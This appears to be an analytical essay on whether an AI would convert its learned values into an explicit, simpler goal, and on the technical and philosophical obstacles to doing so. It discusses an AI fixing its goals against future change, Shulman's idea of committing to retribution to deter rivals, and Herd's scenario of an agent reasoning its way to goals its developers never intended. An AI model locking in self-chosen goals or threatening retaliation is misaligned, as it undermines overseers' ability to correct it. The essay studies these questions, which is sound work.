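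The philosopher Michael Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that simplicity is a virtue in a theory when there are facts for the theory to get right. If two students hand in the same essay, they are much more likely to have worked together than to have each written it alone by chance. The simpler explanation is better because it makes the evidence more probable. The same reasoning could favor a simple moral theory if there are moral facts. If ten kinds of action may each be right or wrong, a theory that treats them separately allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A theory on which a single feature decides every case allows far fewer, so fitting the cases supports it more strongly.

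If there are no moral facts, Zhao sees little reason to sacrifice our intuitions for a simpler theory. An AI could reply that there are facts about its own values, and that a simple account of them might be true. That depends on whether its tendencies have a common cause. Training may have produced each one separately, because each earned reward in its own set of situations.

### Would an agent that values X, Y and Z switch to W?

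Thane Ruthenis raised the same problem in the comments on *Value systematization*. Suppose an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake and discovers that a simpler value, W, would generate all three. Ruthenis sees no reason for it to start caring about W, except as a convenient stand-in of the kind translation produces. To switch, it would need a desire for simplicity strong enough to outweigh the values it was simplifying. But a desire for simplicity alone would lead it to discard all its values, since having none is simplest.

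Ruthenis had earlier described how training might produce such a desire. Early in training, a network has many habits, each of which serves the training objective in its own context. Once the network can plan, training has to give the planner a goal, but the network may not yet have any concept of the training objective. A drive to work out what the habits were for, and then pursue that, might do well in training. Ruthenis still finds this story plausible but convoluted, and came to think it wasn't needed to explain anything.

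Ngo replied that X, Y and Z were never well defined. A person with rules against lying and against causing harm has no procedure for cases where the rules conflict. Ngo gives the example of people who would pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one, but would not push someone in front of it. The same people say that using a lever rather than their hands makes no moral difference. Conservatism would leave them with values that often give no clear answer, while a simpler value would give answers but change their old values. Ngo expects highly capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

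Ruthenis pointed out that people with conflicting rules hesitate but still choose, so one rule must have counted for more. Ruthenis proposed treating each rule as a prediction about what the person will do, and converting that prediction into a utility. One way is to set an action's utility under a rule to the logarithm of the probability that rule assigns it. The person then takes the action with the highest total utility across the rules.

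Ngo answered that this only moves the problem, because the outcome now depends on probabilities that nothing has settled. Suppose the rule against lying gives any lie a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the rule against harm gives any harmful act a probability of 1 in 10,000. The utility of lying is then log(1/1,000), or about −6.9, and the utility of harm is log(1/10,000), or about −9.2, so a person forced to choose would lie. If the probability of a lie were 1 in 100,000 instead, its utility would be about −11.5, and the person would do the harm. These two versions of the person would behave almost identically on an ordinary day, because the rules conflict in only a small share of situations. Everyday behavior therefore reveals very little about which rule should win.

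Ngo seems right that learned values leave many conflicts unsettled, but it doesn't follow that the agent has a reason to do anything about them. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why an agent wouldn't just go with whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people do without thinking. Dai also asked what it would mean for an agent's values not to "make sense".

Going with the stronger feeling works well in familiar situations. As Zhao notes, people make most everyday moral judgments quickly and effortlessly, using a process so complicated that philosophers struggle to describe it. Ngo thinks unsystematized values are often slow to apply to new situations, and cites religious scholars who endlessly debate how an old rule applies to modern life. But someone with many values can rely on rules of thumb, as a utilitarian does.

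Feelings are a worse guide when they depend on how someone describes the choice. In one of Zhao's examples, people call a policy safe when told it has a 90% chance of success, and risky when told it has a 10% chance of failure. An AI with this weakness might approve a plan under one description and reject it under another, so someone who could choose the wording could steer it. The AI therefore has a reason to adopt a procedure for difficult cases, but the procedure can be modest. It could describe each choice in several ways before deciding, or record how it resolved past conflicts and follow its own precedents. It would then have more exceptions than it started with, and still no W.

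### Why humans simplify

Dai suggested four explanations for why people simplify their morals. People may want to reason explicitly about their values, which requires putting them into words, and they cannot reason in words about anything very complicated. Moral philosophers may be competing for status, which they gain by proposing simple theories that fit many intuitions. Ordinary people may want to show that they hold locally popular values, which is easier if the values are easy to state. Or people may have learned that simple theories work well in science and applied the same preference to values, where it may not make sense.

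Dai was unsure how these explanations apply to AI, and they seem to apply unevenly. An AI may want to reason explicitly about its values for the same reasons people do, but it could handle a statement thousands of pages long, so it would not have to leave out as much. It might care little about status, but it could have a strong reason to be easy to understand if humans or other AIs would trust it only when they knew what it wanted. A model trained on human writing could also pick up the habit of looking for simple principles, even if the habit isn't useful to it.

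Training could strengthen that habit. Ngo imagines developers rewarding an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it starts a task. The AI might come to favor intentions it can describe and justify quickly, and further training might then build this preference into its values. It would then be simplifying its values because of how people supervised it, even if nothing else gave it a reason to.

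### Copies, successors and rivals

A person can rely on feelings that nobody else can inspect, but many copies of an AI have to coordinate with each other. If their values have drifted apart, copies that each follow their stronger feeling will reach different decisions in a hard case. A written standard lets them settle the matter by consulting the same text.

An AI has more need to make its values explicit when it designs a successor. If the successor has the same architecture, the AI may be able to pass on its values by copying the relevant weights. But those weights might not fit a different architecture. The AI would then have to train or program its values into the successor, which would require stating them at least well enough to write tests. This is a practical case of Omohundro's point that an AI's future versions need to know its present goals. AI developers already face this problem,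 which is why they write documents describing how their models should behave.

An explicit goal can also help an agent deter rivals. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might add a desire for retribution to its utility function, so that it would punish anyone who harmed it even when doing so left it worse off. Showing the function to a rival would then give the rival a good reason to leave the agent alone. This works only if the rival can read the function and believes that it controls what the agent does, so a disorganized set of learned tendencies would be much less persuasive.

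In the first two cases, though, the AI needs a written standard but doesn't have to follow it. It could use a detailed description of its values to check copies and test successors, while still making its own decisions with its existing network. If the description and its own judgment disagreed, it could correct the description. Replacing its learned values with the description would be a further step, and a risky one if the description had mistakes in it. The explicit goal has to control the AI's decisions only in the deterrence case, because otherwise the threat would be a bluff.

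### Would an AI fix its goals at all?

The blogger nostalgebraist asks why an advanced AI should have one fixed outer goal at all, meaning a goal that the rest of the mind works to achieve and never revises. Omohundro's argument ends with an agent of this kind. But people become far more capable between childhood and middle age while their aims keep changing, so great ability does not seem to require a fixed goal. The argument for goal preservation still gives an AI some reason to fix its goals, but the strength of that reason depends on what the AI values. An AI that cared about learning and being open to persuasion would lose something it valued by making its present goals permanent.

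Ngo emphasizes systematization but expects early artificial general intelligence to be more conservative about it than humans are. Human brains have less capacity and learn from less data than large neural networks, so they have more to gain from compressing what they know. An AI could match our abilities while keeping far more special cases. This is hard to reconcile with Ngo's remark to Ruthenis that most agents strongly value simplicity. If the preference for simplicity comes mostly from a shortage of memory and data, AIs should have a weaker preference than we do. Ngo does expect developers to add further pressure toward simplicity, because it helps models generalize, but that pressure would again come from training rather than from the AI itself.

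Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of language-model agents, thinks they may start examining their goals without being asked. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), he imagines a helpful, well-meaning agent called SuperClaude that can work on long projects. When it finishes one part of a job, it decides what to do next by asking why it was doing that part. The answer is usually a larger part of the job, and eventually the user's request. Most of the time it stops there. But the same habit could lead it to ask why it was following the user's request, and its training has given it no clear answer. If it has learned to clear up uncertainty about its goals, it might try to answer this question too.

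Once an AI began to make its values explicit, competition among its goals could push it further. Herd's example is an agent that wants to make paperclips and collect stamps. It cannot put maximum effort into both, so it must decide which matters more. When it realizes that its future self might decide differently, it has a reason to settle its priorities now and make sure they last. Herd compares this to a liquid becoming solid, because an agent that used to take on whatever goals users gave it would now have firm, explicit beliefs about what it wanted. Herd once hoped this would help alignment by locking in good goals early, but now thinks the agent would first want to be sure which goals were really the most important, and that examining them could lead it to goals its developers did not intend.

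Herd leaves open what the agent would conclude. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful in the way its developers meant. It might decide that its habits imply different goals in different contexts and that it should combine them into one, which would be a full conversion. It might also decide that it is not very goal-directed and return to work. Training, or monitors that read its written reasoning, could keep it from asking what its goals are for some time. In September 2025, Herd found no experiments that directly studied how models reason about their highest-level goals, only anecdotal evidence. In one test session, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 came up, unprompted, with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

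Herd's account of how the process might begin is better than Omohundro's, because it starts with the kind of AI that companies build and does not assume a definite goal. An AI could begin systematizing its values out of ordinary diligence, before weighing the arguments for and against doing so. But Herd's agent has a reason to rank its goals only where they compete, and the ranking could still depend on circumstances.

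### Which reasons favor an explicit goal, and which a simple one

An AI's best reasons to make its values explicit are to coordinate its copies, specify its successors and convince others. It might also want to understand itself. For all these purposes, an accurate statement is better than a short one, except that a rival or a regulator may trust a goal more easily if it is short enough to understand. These are also mostly reasons to have a statement to consult and compare, which an AI can have without giving up its learned values.

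Simplicity has less support as a reason. An AI might like simplicity, or might have picked up the preference from human writing or from how its developers trained it. Limited memory would be a reason to simplify, but probably a weak one for a large AI. Conflicts and gaps in its values give an AI a reason to have some way of deciding, but this could be a broad principle, a long list of precedents, or a habit the AI never puts into words.

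The threat of exploitation, which has had the most attention, does not give an AI a reason to rewrite its values as an explicit goal. An AI can protect itself from money pumps by planning ahead and remembering what it has turned down. If its preferences are circular, it has a reason to break the circle, but it can do that by changing one preference and leaving the rest alone.

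## How an explicit goal could be extracted from learned values

Suppose an AI has decided that it wants an explicit goal. To get one from its learned values, it would have to do roughly six things:

1. Collect evidence of what it values, from its own reports, its choices and the inside of its network.
2. Separate the values it endorses from habits, urges and mere means.
3. Restate the values in a common form, so that it can compare them.
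4. Decide how much each value counts against the others.
5. Extend the result to situations it has never faced.
6. Check the finished goal against the values it started with.

At each step, the AI has to make a choice that the evidence does not determine. For example, an assistant might have learned to reassure users who sound upset, and might sometimes tell them things will turn out better than it has reason to believe.

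### Collecting the evidence

The assistant could start by asking itself what it values, and it might answer that it puts honesty first. But that answer may reflect how its developers trained it to describe itself. People's reports of their own values are not very reliable either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

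The assistant could also study its choices by running copies of itself through millions of invented conversations, which would give it far more evidence than anyone has had about a person. But as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the same choices can come from different combinations of what an agent values, what it believes and how much it cares about the future. The assistant may reassure a user because it values their comfort, because it is too optimistic about their situation, or because it cares more about how they feel now than how they will feel next week. An observer can infer an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it in two environments where its actions have sufficiently different effects, but only if the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into choices.

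Finally, the assistant could look inside its network. It might find a mechanism that responds to signs of distress and makes soothing words more likely. It would then have to decide whether to trust its report that it puts honesty first, its record of choices, some of them dishonest, or this mechanism, which could be a value or just a reflex.

### Sorting values from habits

Thane Ruthenis builds on shard theory to describe how people sort their values. A person has many shards and a planner that looks for plans that satisfy as many of them as possible. Many shards are not goals. Some are simple reactions, such as closing your eyes when someone shines a flashlight in your face, and others apply only in certain settings. The planner has to turn these into goals before it can pursue them, which Ruthenis calls compiling, after the process that translates a program into a form a computer can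 run.

There are often several valid ways to compile a shard into an explicit goal. Someone who panics at the sight of a spider might treat the panic as an unwanted reflex and try to get rid of it, or might conclude that they dislike spiders and want to avoid them. Someone who grew up with strict moral habits might treat the habits as values and become a deontologist, or treat them as rules of thumb for making people happy and become a utilitarian.

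The assistant's tendency to reassure people might be a value, a habit left over from training, a means of keeping users calm enough to help them, or a mistake. One test is whether the assistant endorses the tendency after thinking about it, but the result depends on which of its other tendencies it judges by. If it judges by honesty, reassurance looks like a bad habit. Its concern for people's feelings might instead lead it to see its honesty as bluntness that it should get rid of. Ruthenis adds that people can come to adopt neat but flawed ideologies when this kind of reasoning goes wrong.

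### Wanting the opposite and planning badly

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the sorting problem is worse than it looks. They describe an agent as a pair: a reward function *R*, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behavior. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and errors. If π is the agent's behavior in every possible situation, then a pair explains the agent when

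*p*(*R*) = π

An observer who knows π has to infer *p* and *R* from it. For example, if an AI can give accurate or misleading answers and always gives accurate ones, at least three pairs of *p* and *R* explain its behavior.

| Explanation | Value of an accurate answer | Value of a misleading answer | How the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to be honest and plans well | +1 | −1 | It takes the option it values most |
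| It wants to mislead and plans badly | −1 | +1 | It takes the option it values least |
| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | It gives accurate answers whatever it values |

More observations will not help distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict accurate answers every time. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. For any behavior, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is, so any reward function can explain any behavior.

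The mistake could be very serious if an AI made it while rewriting itself. If the AI adopted the goal in the second row and then fixed its planning, it would start misleading people at every opportunity. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about agents that do not know which reward function is correct. Whatever such an agent does, under some reward function it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

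Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Putting a minus sign in front of both the rewards and the planner in the first row gives the second row, and this makes the program only slightly longer.

The simplest explanations may even be among the worst. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the agent's behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. An explanation in which the agent just behaves this way and wants nothing adds almost nothing to that description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation has to add a lot, such as how strongly each bias affects each decision. Their results assume a programming language in which simple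 operations like reversing a sign have short programs. They also tried measures of simplicity that count running time and found that these did not solve the problem.

The second row is implausible, because an agent that reliably achieves the opposite of what it wants would be very strange. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people constantly make sensible judgments about what others want. But they argue that these judgments rely on shared assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

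An AI could rule out the second row by assuming that it usually gets what it wants, but this assumption does not settle the more realistic disputes. Suppose the assistant is honest in 95 conversations out of 100 and too reassuring in the other five, all with upset users. It might value honesty and sometimes slip, or it might value honesty except when people are upset. It usually gets what it wants in both cases, so the assumption can't distinguish between them.

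*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests learning how rewards relate to behavior from agents whose rewards are known. An AI could train other networks to pursue goals it had chosen, study how those goals affected their behavior, and then use what it learned to infer its own goals from its own behavior. It would have to assume that it plans the way those networks do.

The AI could also keep a set of possible goals instead of choosing one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes finding all the reward functions that fit the evidence and choosing the behavior whose lowest score across them is highest. This is reasonable when the remaining goals are similar. But if the set includes a goal and its exact opposite, whatever helps with one hurts the other, so the AI would first need some normative assumptions to narrow the set.

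### What the AI could learn by reading its own network

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about an observer who sees only behavior. In an appendix, they consider what happens when the observer can also read the agent's program. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

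Alice's program could show which goal she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. But the program shows her goal only if the variable labeled as her chance of winning represents that chance.

The parts of a neural network aren't labeled, but an AI that could edit copies of itself could test its guesses about them. For instance, it could increase whatever seemed to represent the chance of winning and see whether the copy became more or less likely to call a bet. These tests provide evidence that behavior alone cannot, because two networks that behave identically may respond differently to the same edit. That evidence should be enough to reject the theory that an honest AI is an incompetent liar. If the theory were true, the AI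 should be able to find something in its network that ranks misleading answers above honest ones and something else that reverses the ranking.

Reading the network would help less with the assistant's tendency to reassure people. The assistant might trace every step from a user's distress to its own soothing reply and still not know whether the tendency was a value or a bad habit, because it would need a standard for telling them apart. A model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many human assumptions about the difference, but these vary between cultures and can change in response to arguments. The assistant's conclusion might depend on which arguments it happened to consider first.

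It may also be hard to separate a value from the rest of the network. In *Ah Motiva 2*, the blogger tsvibt argues that a human value is spread across many parts of the mind. Caring about a friend includes noticing them in the street more readily than an acquaintance, and having skills that work better when they are around. Someone who forgot everything they knew about the friend might still feel warmth on seeing them, but the feeling could soon fade. If an AI's values are like this, extracting one would mean extracting much of the network too.

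tsvibt allows that this may be a peculiarity of human minds, and that a trusted note saying someone is a good friend could preserve part of the friendship. But even a note depends on the mind that reads it. To value blueberries, a person has to be able to recognize blueberries, which they learned to do with their eyes and hands. If the assistant's explicit goal mentioned upset users, it would still need its network to identify them.

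### Choosing a form

Before the assistant can compare its values, it has to put them in the same form. Many of its learned tendencies are probably rules of the kind "if a user sounds upset, reassure them". There are several ways to turn this rule into a utility function:

- **Fewer upset people is better.** The assistant would have a reason to look for upset people who never contacted it, or to stop people from hearing bad news.
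- **Users should leave a conversation happier than they came.** The assistant would care about its own users but have no interest in anyone else.
- **The assistant should reassure upset users itself.** It would not care whether other AIs did the same, or whether the reassurance worked.

These goals could lead to the same behavior in every training conversation, because the assistant talked to one user at a time and had little influence on anything else. The third goal is closest to the original rule, but the assistant might reasonably object that it misses the rule's purpose.

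Some values are hard to express as a ranking of outcomes. tsvibt's example is someone who values parliamentary government. They want a parliament to decide on budgets and laws, without being committed to any particular budget or law. In principle, they could rank all possible decisions by what the parliament would choose, but to do this in advance they might have to simulate all its debates. Writing down the procedure is much easier. An explicit goal can be a program, so it can include procedures, but an AI that wrote its goal as a ranking of outcomes might distort or lose such values.

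### Setting weights and extending the goal

The assistant also has to decide how much weight to give honesty relative to reassurance. The better an agent is at getting what it wants, the less its behavior may reveal about this weighting. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a no-regret learner, roughly an agent whose average results approach those of the best fixed strategy. From its behavior, an observer can generally work out only which action it prefers in each situation, not how it ranks the other actions or how strongly it prefers its favorite. If the agent instead makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones, in a known pattern, an observer can estimate how much it cares about each.

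The assistant could examine its network to measure how strongly each tendency influences its decisions. But a tendency may be strong because training happened to reinforce it often, and the assistant may think it deserves less weight. The assistant must also choose a rule for combining its values, since different rules can favor different values even with the same weights.

The evidence becomes weaker still when the assistant extends the goal to new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI that recommends treatments for a disease and has learned exactly how well each one works for ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far, but they imply opposite treatments for the new patients.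 On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's preference for one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. In other examples, an observer can rule out some choices.

The AI in this example has a definite goal, and the uncertainty is about its beliefs, which it could consult if it could read them. An AI extending its own values to unfamiliar cases may have nothing to consult, if Ngo is right that values often don't cover such cases.

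### A test with written principles

Researchers have tried a small version of the whole process on sets of human judgments. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses written principles to judge a model's answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go in the other direction: they start with judgments and look for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. Each judgment records which of two texts someone preferred. The method has five steps:

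1. A language model looks at each pair of texts and suggests rules that might explain the preference, such as choosing the more polite text.
2. A program groups similar rules together.
3. It keeps one rule from each group at random.
4. A language model works out which text each remaining rule favors in each pair, and the program compares this with the recorded preferences.
5. The program discards rules that do not help or that apply to less than 10% of pairs, and keeps the best few.

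The researchers then give the finished list, or constitution, to a language model, ask it to judge pairs of texts, and count how often its judgments match the original ones. Random choices would match 50% of the time. The results below are averages over six runs, and the last column shows how the same model did without a constitution.

| Judgments to reproduce | Agreement with a constitution | Agreement without one |
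|---|---|---|
| Made from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| Made from three ordinary rules: be truthful, helpful and polite | 92.2% | 100% |
| The ordinary rules reversed | 84.4% | 0% |
| Human judgments from a dataset called AlpacaEval | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| The same human judgments reversed | 66.4% | 26.9% |

For the artificial judgments, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the constitutions and was tested on the same 30 pairs it had learned from. For the human judgments, GPT-4o wrote each constitution from 65 pairs and then judged 65 others.

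The constitutions failed to reproduce 31.5% of the human judgments, but some of these failures may have had nothing to do with whether people can put their values into words. Four people judged each pair, and Findeis and colleagues used the majority's choice and broke ties at random, which no principle could predict. The model might also have misapplied a good principle, or a longer list might have worked better. Even without a constitution, GPT-4o missed 27.4%. The 4-point difference is a better guide to how much the short list reduced accuracy, although results with a constitution varied by about 3 points from run to run.

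The constitutions reproduced 68.5% of the judgments, but GPT-4o did slightly better without one, so this figure is no evidence that the principles captured much. The reversed judgments are more informative, because the constitution raised agreement with them from 26.9% to 66.4%. But Findeis and colleagues think a few contrary principles may lead the model to adopt an opposite persona, even in cases the principles do not cover. If so, the constitution may have worked partly by prompting the model to reverse its usual preferences.

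Even a constitution that reproduced every judgment might not contain the reasons people had for making them. Findeis and colleagues emphasize that very different constitutions can reproduce judgments equally well, and that a principle can match people's choices without having influenced them. In three of the six AlpacaEval runs, the constitution included a principle that favored wordy or repetitive answers, while at least one constitution from the same dataset favored concise ones. Each run used a different sample of judgments, which may explain some of the difference, but an AI that examined only a sample of its own choices would have the same problem.

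### Principles need an interpreter

A list of principles does not settle what to do when two of them conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by applying the same lists of 30 principles in several ways, using three sets of human judgments and six language models. In one method, they gave a language model the whole list and let it choose between two texts. In another, they determined which text each principle favored and went with the majority. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. Agreement rose to 78.4% after the researchers removed weak principles and rewrote vague ones.

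The models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they gave the same answer about which text it favored roughly 73% of the time. A single model asked twice gave the same answer about 81% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it.

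An AI that wants its goal to be separate from the rest of its mind may not achieve this by writing the goal in words. If it writes "be honest unless this would be cruel" and relies on its network to decide what is cruel, much of the goal is still in the network. If the network changes, the same words may lead to different decisions.

An AI could reduce its reliance on an interpreter by stating its values as formulas. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn such formulas from behavior. For each value on a given list, the algorithm learns a function that scores how well an action serves that value in a given situation. It then learns how much weight each agent gives each value, and represents the agent's overall goal as the weighted sum of these scores. The paper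 applies the method to a simulated firefighter and to simulated drivers choosing routes on a network modeled on Shanghai's roads.

The result is an explicit goal, but the researchers settled several of the hardest questions in advance. They chose the values, assumed that values were the main influence on behavior, and assumed that a weighted sum was the right way to combine them. In the driving example, the values were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. If two values nearly always favor the same route, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices which one matters to them. An AI could design test cases where its values favor different actions, but these would tend to be unusual situations where its training gave it less guidance.

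### Whether values can be codified

Some philosophers doubt that anyone, however careful, could state what a good person values as a set of principles. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argues that a virtuous person knows what to do by seeing what matters in each situation, and that if someone tried to write this knowledge down as rules, cases would keep turning up in which following the rules was clearly wrong. He draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to argue that even continuing the series 2, 4, 6 depends on sharing other people's sense of what counts as going on in the same way, which no further rule can replace. The disagreements between Clifford and colleagues' models are a modest practical example of the same difficulty.

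W. D. Ross, who took a more moderate position, thought there were general duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, but no fixed ranking among them. When they conflict, a person has to judge which is more important in the circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross accepted general principles about what counts for or against an action but apparently not about what to do overall. An AI with values like this could complete the third step of the conversion by listing them, but could get stuck on the fourth, because any fixed weights it gave them would sometimes be wrong.

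Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that a consideration always counts in the same direction. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back to you, but not if I find out that you stole it from a library. On this view, called particularism, principles are at best reminders of what can matter. Critics reply that the basic reason is something deeper, such as respect for the rightful owner, rather than the borrowing itself, and that it counts the same way in both cases. They also point to reasons that never seem to change direction, such as the fact that an action would make an animal suffer.

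If Dancy is right, an AI cannot state its values one at a time and then add them up, because the importance of each may depend on all the others. It would have to consider them in combination. Twenty features that may each be present or absent give 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576, which a computer could work through but a person could not. Real situations have many more than 20 relevant features, though, so an AI would need patterns that cover many combinations at once.

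The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives another motive for particularism, which is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history and none has won wide agreement for theirs. This is less of a worry for an AI describing itself, because it needs an accurate account of what one agent cares about and does not have to persuade anyone else to care about the same things.

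A digital AI also has an advantage over McDowell's virtuous person. It makes every decision by running a finite program on finite data, so its weights already contain a complete code for its judgments. McDowell could accept this, because the weights are not principles that someone without that judgment could understand and apply. But the AI may not need such principles. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) agrees that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and suggests that an AI learn them statistically. The AI could then use what it learned to score each outcome. An AI could do the same with its own values by training a second network to score outcomes and consulting it for every decision. The second network would count as an explicit goal even if nobody could summarize it.

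### How long a faithful goal would be

A faithful goal might be enormous, but its length also depends on how the AI writes it. Clifford and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose an AI has 31 principles, each of which votes for one of two options. The rule "do what most of them favor" fits on one line. Written as a decision tree, which asks about one principle at a time and branches on the answer, the same rule would need at least 2¹⁵, or 32,768, endpoints. For a different rule, which ranks the principles and follows the highest one that applies, a tree with 63 endpoints would be enough. So an AI that saw only a long list of exceptions in its behavior might be missing a short formula that explained them.

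At the other extreme, the AI could write a goal that perfectly matched its past behavior but was no help. One of the degenerate explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent would do anyway and 0 to everything else. An AI could adopt this as its explicit goal by including its whole network in the definition. It would keep all its values, but also every habit and mistake it had hoped to remove, and the goal would be slightly longer than the network itself.

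Between these extremes, the AI would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter goal. In one of Findeis and colleagues' tests, on judgments made from three known rules, one principle reproduced 52% of the judgments, three reproduced 75%, five reproduced 87% and ten reproduced 90%. A few principles were enough to reproduce most of these judgments, but the judgments had been made from simple rules. An AI's learned values may not follow simple rules. The AI could still write a short goal, but it would have to choose which of its values to leave out.

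## Whether the converted goal is still the same goal

An AI that leaves some of its values out of a short goal needs a way to tell whether what remains is still its own goal. There are at least three standards it could use:

1. **Past agreement:** the new goal ranks the options in every past case the way the learned values did.
2. **Full agreement:** the new goal ranks the options in every possible case the way the learned values would.
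3. **Informed acceptance:** the original AI would accept the new goal if it knew all the relevant facts, including what the goal would lead it to do.

### How the standards come apart

A goal that meets the standard of full agreement also meets past agreement, but otherwise a goal can meet one standard and fail another. For example, the assistant that is honest in 95 conversations out of 100 is too reassuring in the other five. The goal "always be honest" fails past agreement because it reverses the assistant's choices in those five. The assistant might still accept the goal if it came to see those choices as lapses. A goal that included the assistant's whole network would pass full agreement, but the assistant might reject it because it would preserve the lapses.

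Full agreement is also a hard test to apply to an AI whose learned values have gaps. If those values don't rank two options, a goal that does rank them differs from the values. On a strict reading, a goal that ranks every pair of options can't be the same as values with gaps. On a looser reading, the new goal only has to avoid reversing any ranking the AI already has, but many incompatible goals can pass that test.

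Informed acceptance seems closest to what an AI trying to preserve its goals would want, but which goal the AI accepts may depend on how it becomes informed. Carlsmith discusses an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a choice of utility function. Reflection could therefore lead an AI to any of several consistent goals. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise expects the first AI minds to be messy enough that their final goals will depend on the details of how they reflect. If the order in which an AI considers arguments affects which goal it accepts, the AI could require a goal that it would accept in any order, but there may be no such goal.

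### Tasks and requests

A small example shows how much can depend on the choice of standard. Suppose an AI carries out tasks that people request, and let *t* be the number of tasks it completes and *r* the number of requests it honors. In every past case, somebody had requested each task it completed, so *t* and *r* were equal. "Maximize *t*", "maximize *r*" and "maximize their average" therefore rank all the past cases in the same order.

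The AI then gets a new kind of choice. It can take option A, completing 1,000 tasks that nobody requested and honoring no requests, or option B, honoring ten requests and so completing ten tasks.

| Goal | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize *t* | 1,000 | 10 | A |
| Maximize *r* | 0 | 10 | B |
| Maximize the average of *t* and *r* | 500 | 10 | A |

The average leads to the same choice as ignoring requests altogether, even though it treats tasks and requests equally. More generally, if the AI gives *t* a weight of *w* and *r* a weight of 1 − *w*, A scores 1,000*w* and B scores 10. The AI chooses A whenever *w* is greater than 0.01, so it would abandon all ten requests even if it gave requests 98% of the weight. If it instead multiplied *t* by *r* and took the square root, which also treats tasks and requests equally, A would score 0 and B would score 10, so it would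 choose B.

The AI's learned values do not rank A against B. Its network would produce a decision if forced to, but the decision might change with the wording of the options. All three goals meet the standard of past agreement. They fail full agreement on the strict reading but, as far as this choice goes, pass on the loose reading. One, several or none of them might meet the standard of informed acceptance.

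### Changing values or making them definite

Suppose the AI adopts "maximize *t*". Has it changed its values, or made them definite for the first time?

One reason to call this a change is that the AI used to have no preference between A and B, and would now work hard to get A. It might previously have asked its users what they wanted, but now it has no need to. Another reason is that "maximize *t*" and "maximize *r*" have an equal claim to be the same goal as the learned values, since nothing in the AI's past favors either. If both were the same as the learned values, they would be the same as each other, but they lead to different choices. So neither is the same as what the AI started with.

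On the other hand, making something more precise does not have to contradict it. Suppose a law gives certain rights to adults without saying when adulthood begins, and a legislature later sets the age at 18. It could have chosen 19. The two definitions conflict, but either may be an acceptable way to complete the old law. An AI could complete its values in the same way. If it never preferred option B to option A, it can choose A without giving up anything it wanted. Ngo took essentially this view when he told Ruthenis that conflicts between values are not well defined before systematization.

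The second answer seems right about the choice between A and B alone, provided the AI really had no preference. If it had one it hadn't noticed, it could be wrong about what that preference was. But the AI is adopting a goal for all its future choices. Suppose it can either honor ten urgent requests or complete 11 trivial tasks that nobody wants. Its learned values might clearly favor the requests, even though it has never faced such a choice, while "maximize *t*" would make it choose the tasks. A single conversion can therefore make some of an AI's values definite and change others.

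The AI also can't settle the matter by asking how satisfied it would be afterwards, because it would favor whichever goal it had adopted. After adopting "maximize *t*", it would consider "maximize *r*" a terrible mistake that would have lost it 990 tasks in this one choice, but if it had adopted "maximize *r*", it would be just as glad to have avoided "maximize *t*".

### Why strong optimization magnifies small differences

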